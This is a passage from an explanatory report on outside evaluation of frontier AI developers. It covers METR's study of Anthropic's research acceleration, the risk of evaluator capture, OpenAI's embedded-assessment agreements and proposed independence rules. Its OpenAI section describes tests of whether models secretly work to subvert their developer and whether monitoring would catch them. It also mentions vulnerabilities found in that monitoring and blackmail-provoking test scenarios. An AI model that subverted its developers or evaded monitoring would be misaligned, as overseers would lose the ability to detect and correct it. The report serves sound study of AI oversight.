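#### The November assessment of research speed

On 5 November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they still didn't have unrestricted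 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

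Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI is a plausible cause of progress that is, or that the company expects to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen its unredacted version, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

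Readers can't tell from the public evidence which side of the threshold the true value falls on, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well to both sides. METR had seen more evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

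According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing evidence included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learn that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but not why. Mowshowitz, the blogger who defended the blackmail experiments in his posts as thezvi, infers that METR's full case is stronger than the part it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. The redacted evidence could therefore be more informative than the public figures without being decisive.

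#### Two versions of one estimate

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its own estimate. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

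Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but the one Anthropic published put the company clearly below its own threshold. Anthropic had some justification, because according to the private version, the central estimate was also more likely to be too high than too low. But the public wording left out the admission that the true figure might exceed two. The two versions are better evidence of selective reporting than most outsiders can get, because both are statements by the same company about the same estimate.

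In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Evidence about capture

An evaluator is captured if it has come to serve the interests of the company it is meant to scrutinise. METR's three pieces of work on Anthropic from the autumn came with different terms:

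| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | ten working days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | the private risk report only | could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Research speed, November | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | could redact it, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

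The study with the deepest access had the heaviest redactions. One would expect this even from an honest developer, because an evaluator who has seen more secrets has more to leave out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. METR could have avoided redactions by using only public information, but it could not then have learned about the private version of Anthropic's estimate.

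METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions in October and November, and again in May, when it reviewed the February risk report. This agreement might look suspicious, but in May METR also criticised Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR replied that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

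Three agreements are only weak evidence of capture, because an independent evaluator would also have agreed if the risk really was low. Suppose that a captured evaluator always agrees, that an independent one would have agreed 90 per cent of the time, and that a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. After three agreements, the chance that the evaluator is captured rises only to

1 / (1 + 0.9³) = 58 per cent.

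Criticism that harms the company is more informative. If an independent evaluator had a 60 per cent chance of saying publicly that its host had plausibly crossed a safety threshold, and a captured one only a 15 per cent chance, that statement alone would lower the chance of capture from 58 to about 26 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the three verdicts weren't fully independent, but more realistic figures would probably lead to the same conclusion.

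A sophisticated developer might tolerate some criticism because it makes an evaluator's reassurance more believable. That could explain why Anthropic tolerated a complaint about a miscounted survey answer. It explains less convincingly why Anthropic tolerated the finding about the threshold, which came out the same week Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might soon meet that threshold.

The reviews therefore make it unlikely that METR simply publishes what Anthropic wants, but they don't rule out subtler effects. In October METR worked from a document that Anthropic had written, so the company had largely decided which evidence METR would consider. METR also didn't conclude in any of the three reviews that the risk was high. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would renew the access of an evaluator that did, including METR's staff when they decide how to word a finding.

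Anthropic could have avoided this criticism by refusing METR's requests. Mowshowitz gives it credit for allowing the investigation, although he would have liked fewer redactions. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report without the company's permission.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. It promised each of them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

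Apollo has the most detailed published terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. They will test four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
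- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored warnings from a monitoring system for a month. If the system's records show this, Apollo can publish it. If there are no records, OpenAI can keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain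 how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives it control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The largest run is a sensible choice if more training produces more capable and more worrying models, though METR won't be able to say much about other runs. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In an earlier three-week exercise, listed in METR's *Updates* under 22 October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring.

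Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy the company, which gives them an unusual reason to stay on good terms.

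Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September, since they give evaluators access only to selected resources for a particular assessment, much less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers also objected to the conditions, and other critics objected to the limits on access. The agreements may still lead to fuller access, since OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

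### Whether companies act on outside findings

An evaluator can get good access, publish freely and still have no effect on the company. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published two days after OpenAI signed its agreements, examines how often companies respond to evaluations. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The study classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety policies.

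Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings (86 per cent of the total) without saying so. A developer may keep a repair quiet because describing it would help attackers, or because it doesn't want to credit an outsider with finding the problem. People outside the company can't tell these repaired faults from the ones it left alone. The study also covers only published findings, so it can't show how companies respond to findings they persuade evaluators to leave out.

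A developer can get much of the benefit of admitting outside evaluators without changing its models if customers and politicians are reassured by the evaluators' presence and seldom ask what the company did about their findings. A report harms the developer more if somebody follows it up, but governments rarely do so with binding measures. The Belfer researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

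## Rules meant to keep evaluators independent

Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed rules to reduce developers' control over who tests their models, on what terms, and what the testers publish. Each rule weakens one incentive but usually leaves others unchanged.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard and checklist called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, nine months before its open letter on embedded evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

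SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, groups the conditions under five headings: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so it can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. Some companies cover the cost of its tests and others pay nothing, and its public reports disclose which. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to redact a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

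Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 is also lax about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a tester from worrying about future access. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While the man is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

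Some mild ties exist among the Forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and that a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. He calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but such ties can't show that, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic this autumn is evidence against it.

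The members' own interests may have influenced what they excluded and what they allowed. The Forum's letter excludes consultancies such as Accenture, while AEF-1, if Bak-Coleman reads it correctly, allows funding from donors who have invested in developers, which would include one source of METR's money. This needn't have been deliberate, since people tend to notice other people's conflicts of interest before their own.

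### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing an incentive doesn't remove it, but it does let readers take it into account. A reader who knows that Anthropic employees gave 32 per cent of Transluce's 2025 revenue can look harder at what Transluce writes about Anthropic. However, *Audit Cards* found that most of the evaluation reports it analysed omitted conflicts of interest, the auditors' backgrounds, and the type of access they had. Even when a tie is disclosed, readers can't tell from the disclosure how much to adjust a result, or even in which direction.

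Under AEF-1, people should recuse themselves from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues in *Key Institutional Considerations*. If a harsh report lowered a developer's share price by 2 per cent, an evaluator with $500,000 of its shares would lose $10,000, while a former employee with $20 million of shares would lose $400,000. The rule therefore matters most for evaluators who used to work for developers.

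Recusal doesn't address the hope of a future job, which in the earlier example was worth $300,000 to an evaluator who owned no shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. An evaluator who has to wait two years before joining a developer has less reason to please it now. But few people are qualified to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for developers, so long waiting periods would make good evaluators even scarcer.

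### Fees, advice and rotation

Apollo Research and SecureBio already refuse pay that depends on the result, though both could still lose future contracts. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because a tester who earned a bonus for each failure could count one as several or report trivial ones. They would instead pay evaluators for reaching agreed stages, such as completing data collection and submitting the final assessment.

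Evaluators may also want to sell other services to the company they test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

A ban on selling advice to Anthropic wouldn't affect the $50 million of consulting profit in the earlier Accenture example, because that money comes from other clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's broader condition, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, would at least end the formal partnership between Accenture and Anthropic. If that removed the whole $50 million, the chance of exposure needed to keep the tester strict would fall from 137.5 per cent, which is impossible, to 12.5 per cent.

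Neither rule covers free advice. METR reports that it has continued to help AI companies develop their safety policies. It may later have to judge a company by a policy it helped shape, and criticising that policy would mean criticising its own work.

Rotation limits how much repeat business a tester can lose. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an assessor working with a single company be replaced after a set period, similar to a rule for companies listed in Britain. Suppose the work is worth $1 million a year and the tester has to leave after two more years. Being strict risks at most $2 million, compared with $5 million if the tester could stay for five years. If being exposed as lenient would cost it $40 million, a 5 per cent chance of exposure is enough to keep it strict, compared with 12.5 per cent without rotation.

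Charnock and colleagues add that rotating evaluators can reduce bias from familiarity. But a new team has to learn how the company works before it can find much, and there may be no other team with the right skills.

### Registered plans and publication of all results

Testers and developers can also bias the evidence by deciding what to report after seeing the results. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to record a plan before testing. The plan would state the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it could affect, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Evaluators could change the plan if they documented and justified the change. Their reports would separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

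If AI testers had to register their plans in advance and report every test they ran, a developer that ran 12 benchmarks and published the six on which its model led would have to disclose that it ran 12. A tester who tried 200 scenarios to provoke one case of blackmail would have to report the other 199. Registration wouldn't make the choice of tests fairer, because a developer could run all 12 benchmarks privately and register only the six on which it expected to win. A developer could also use a registered plan to prepare its model for the test, unless the evaluator withheld the details until afterwards.

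Plans are less useful for red-teaming, where testers have to follow up on surprises. Kalkar and colleagues allow for this, but they would make payment depend partly on whether the evaluator followed the approved plan. An evaluator who noticed something odd on the last day might not investigate it, to avoid the paperwork.

Publishing every result prevents a developer from picking the most favourable report. Suppose that three competent testers each have an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious fault, independently of one another. If the developer can publish any one of their reports, the chance that at least one report misses the fault is

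1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent,

although none of the testers was lenient. If the developer has to publish all three, the chance that readers don't learn of the fault is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

Full publication would also reveal secrets and dangerous information. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm. Kalkar and colleagues propose several levels of disclosure. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. Regulators or courts would get it if the company needed to correct something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The oversight body could also publish a list of every evaluation that began, including any that a developer cancelled, to show more of the selection behind published results without revealing secrets.

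Kalkar and colleagues also propose a way to make companies act on the findings. A company could dispute a finding or fix the fault, and the evaluator would then test the model again. Unresolved problems would stay in the assessment record. But the public wouldn't see the whole record, so pressure to fix those problems would come mainly from the overseer and regulators.

### Pooled fees and assigned testers

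The most ambitious remedy would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would require companies to pay fees into a common fund, based on the expected amount and complexity of the testing. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them.

Evaluators would apply for a job by submitting a test plan. A committee would first check their expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among those that met the requirements. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The oversight body would check a mix of randomly selected evaluations, high-stakes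 ones and those that drew credible complaints.

The design also tries to reduce developers' control over access. A neutral authority would make binding decisions in disputes about which information a company had to provide. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass the evaluation by withholding information.

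The Gujarat trial supports this combination of central assignment and repeat tests. Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Main limitation as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | companies and broker-dealers, by law | oversees auditors but doesn't assign them |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's "skilled person" reviews | the firm under review | the firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
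| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | relies on Meta to keep adding money |
| International Accord on garment factory safety | clothing brands, on a sliding scale | brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | the US government and vehicle makers | needs some public money |

The American accounting board is the main model for collecting fees, but it is a weaker precedent for assigning testers. Its compulsory fees pay for the board itself, while companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The board makes lenient auditing riskier, but auditors still have a financial reason to be lenient. A pooled fund for AI would therefore go further than American accounting does. Drug regulation is a closer precedent, because American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products and can't take a drug to a different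 regulator.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested a simpler fund in 2025. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. At that rate, it would take $400 billion of capital spending to raise the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture. They would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. That would be quicker than passing a law, but companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

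In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Kalkar and colleagues propose one institution to provide both accreditation and funding, with the two functions governed separately so that the people who assign work don't also decide who is qualified. The employers of Kalkar and colleagues include Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could gain work or grants from a compulsory fund.

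A fund's power to assign testers depends on there being enough of them. If only three organisations can test for a certain risk, and a developer gets two of them disqualified, the developer has effectively chosen the third. The fund also can't stop individual evaluators from hoping for a job at the developer.

Most of these proposals deal with safety assessments and would not apply to the benchmark scores that developers report with a new model. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes extending outside testing to all of those scores. It also says that testing organisations should not depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on their boards.

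### What the laws require

American legislators have mostly dealt with whether testing happens and who is qualified to do it. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of state and federal measures includes these:

| Measure | Status | Who has to be tested | Who approves testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | enacted July 2026 | large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | no body specified |
| California SB 813 | enacted September 2026 | nobody | Government Operations Agency |
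| Connecticut HB 5222 | enacted May 2026 | nobody; pilot with up to five testing organisations | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | federal bill, introduced July 2026 | very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act | federal discussion draft, June 2026 | frontier models, every six months | CAISI |

The survey doesn't mention a pooled fund or central assignment of testers in any of these measures, so developers would presumably choose and pay their own testers. It also doesn't list any rule that would give the public access to the findings.

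The Illinois law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. Its effect will depend heavily on what "financially independent" means. If an audit fee counts as financial dependence, developers can't pay their own auditors and someone else has to fund the audits. If it doesn't, the phrase may exclude only shareholdings and large side contracts, and auditors will still have a reason to want the developer's business next year.

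In California, evaluators can apply for official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers can hire a designated evaluator to get an official-looking assessment, but they don't have to, so those that fear the result can go without. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Some provisions could even encourage leniency. The Great American AI Act would protect testers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would give them less reason to be careful. That protection might also encourage blunt reports, since developers couldn't easily sue over them. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives it a stronger reason to look for a tester who will report favourably.

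The European Union relies on a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when independent assessments are required. Developers appoint the assessors, so the payment problem remains unless someone else pays them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent these assessors should be.

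The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office up-to-date documentation about a model on request, but only recommends that they publish it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself, in which case the developer does not choose the tester. In comments on draft rules for these evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed a list of the access that the Commission could demand. The list included the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The AI Act itself mentions only access through the developer's interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

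### The risk of lenient firms

Compulsory testing could create demand for firms that readily pass their clients. Government approval didn't stop credit rating agencies from giving overly generous ratings before 2008. Approval can exclude incompetent testers, but a competent firm can still be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation could become a routine checklist, which would cost everyone less but find fewer problems.

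Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for friendly auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman also asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. An overseer would help only if it repeated some of the tests, since checking an auditor's paperwork wouldn't reveal that the auditor had stopped looking for problems a day early.

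Compulsory testing can also make evaluators more independent by giving them more clients. An evaluator with eight clients that all need annual audits can risk annoying one of them more easily than an evaluator with only one willing client. The Illinois law could have this effect if enough companies count as large developers. If only four or five do, each will remain important to the firms that audit it.

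### A shared view of risk

Approved testers could all be honest and still overlook the same problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people or protect companies more than the public. It says many evaluators and developers share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". The center is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

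A second evaluation is less valuable when the evaluators think alike. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent. If they always miss the same faults, the second evaluation adds nothing and the chance remains 30 per cent.

The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* would go further in joint tests and put each participant in charge of at least one category of harm, including how to measure it. Each would also get its own access and computing power instead of relying on the lead organisation. Without these measures, a new evaluator may only get to run a test designed by another organisation.

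Kalkar and colleagues would fund new evaluators and include people who know the settings where companies deploy AI, such as schools. They criticise current laws for concentrating on catastrophic risk, partly because an evaluator who spends a month on biological weapons can't spend that month on hiring software. Some specialisation is unavoidable, since few people can test for both. Developers and donors now mostly decide how to divide the money, but a public body can at least make that decision openly.

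### The burden of proof

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI object to relying on evaluations at all. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so the campaigners think companies should have to prove that their work is safe before continuing. Evaluations instead tend to let companies continue until somebody finds a danger, and testers admit they can't prove a model safe. The campaigners also argue that testing has taken money and talented people away from efforts to pass stricter laws.

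According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A tester who ran out of time would find no such risk, so the government would not act. In the earlier example of a ten-day test, if companies could release any model in which testers did not find the fault, about 61 of every 100 models with the fault would reach the public. If companies instead needed positive evidence of safety, they would have a reason to give testers more time.

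Defenders of evaluation argue that a law restricting dangerous models needs somebody who can identify those models. American drug regulation developed gradually, and regulators already existed when Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Testing is therefore useful preparation for stricter laws, though this history doesn't show that such laws will follow.

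The proposed finding of "insufficient evidence" could move part of the burden back to developers, because a developer that withheld information would not pass. The developer could still release the model unless a law or regulator stopped it, since Kalkar and colleagues treat evaluators' findings as evidence for regulators and courts, which would decide what to do about them.
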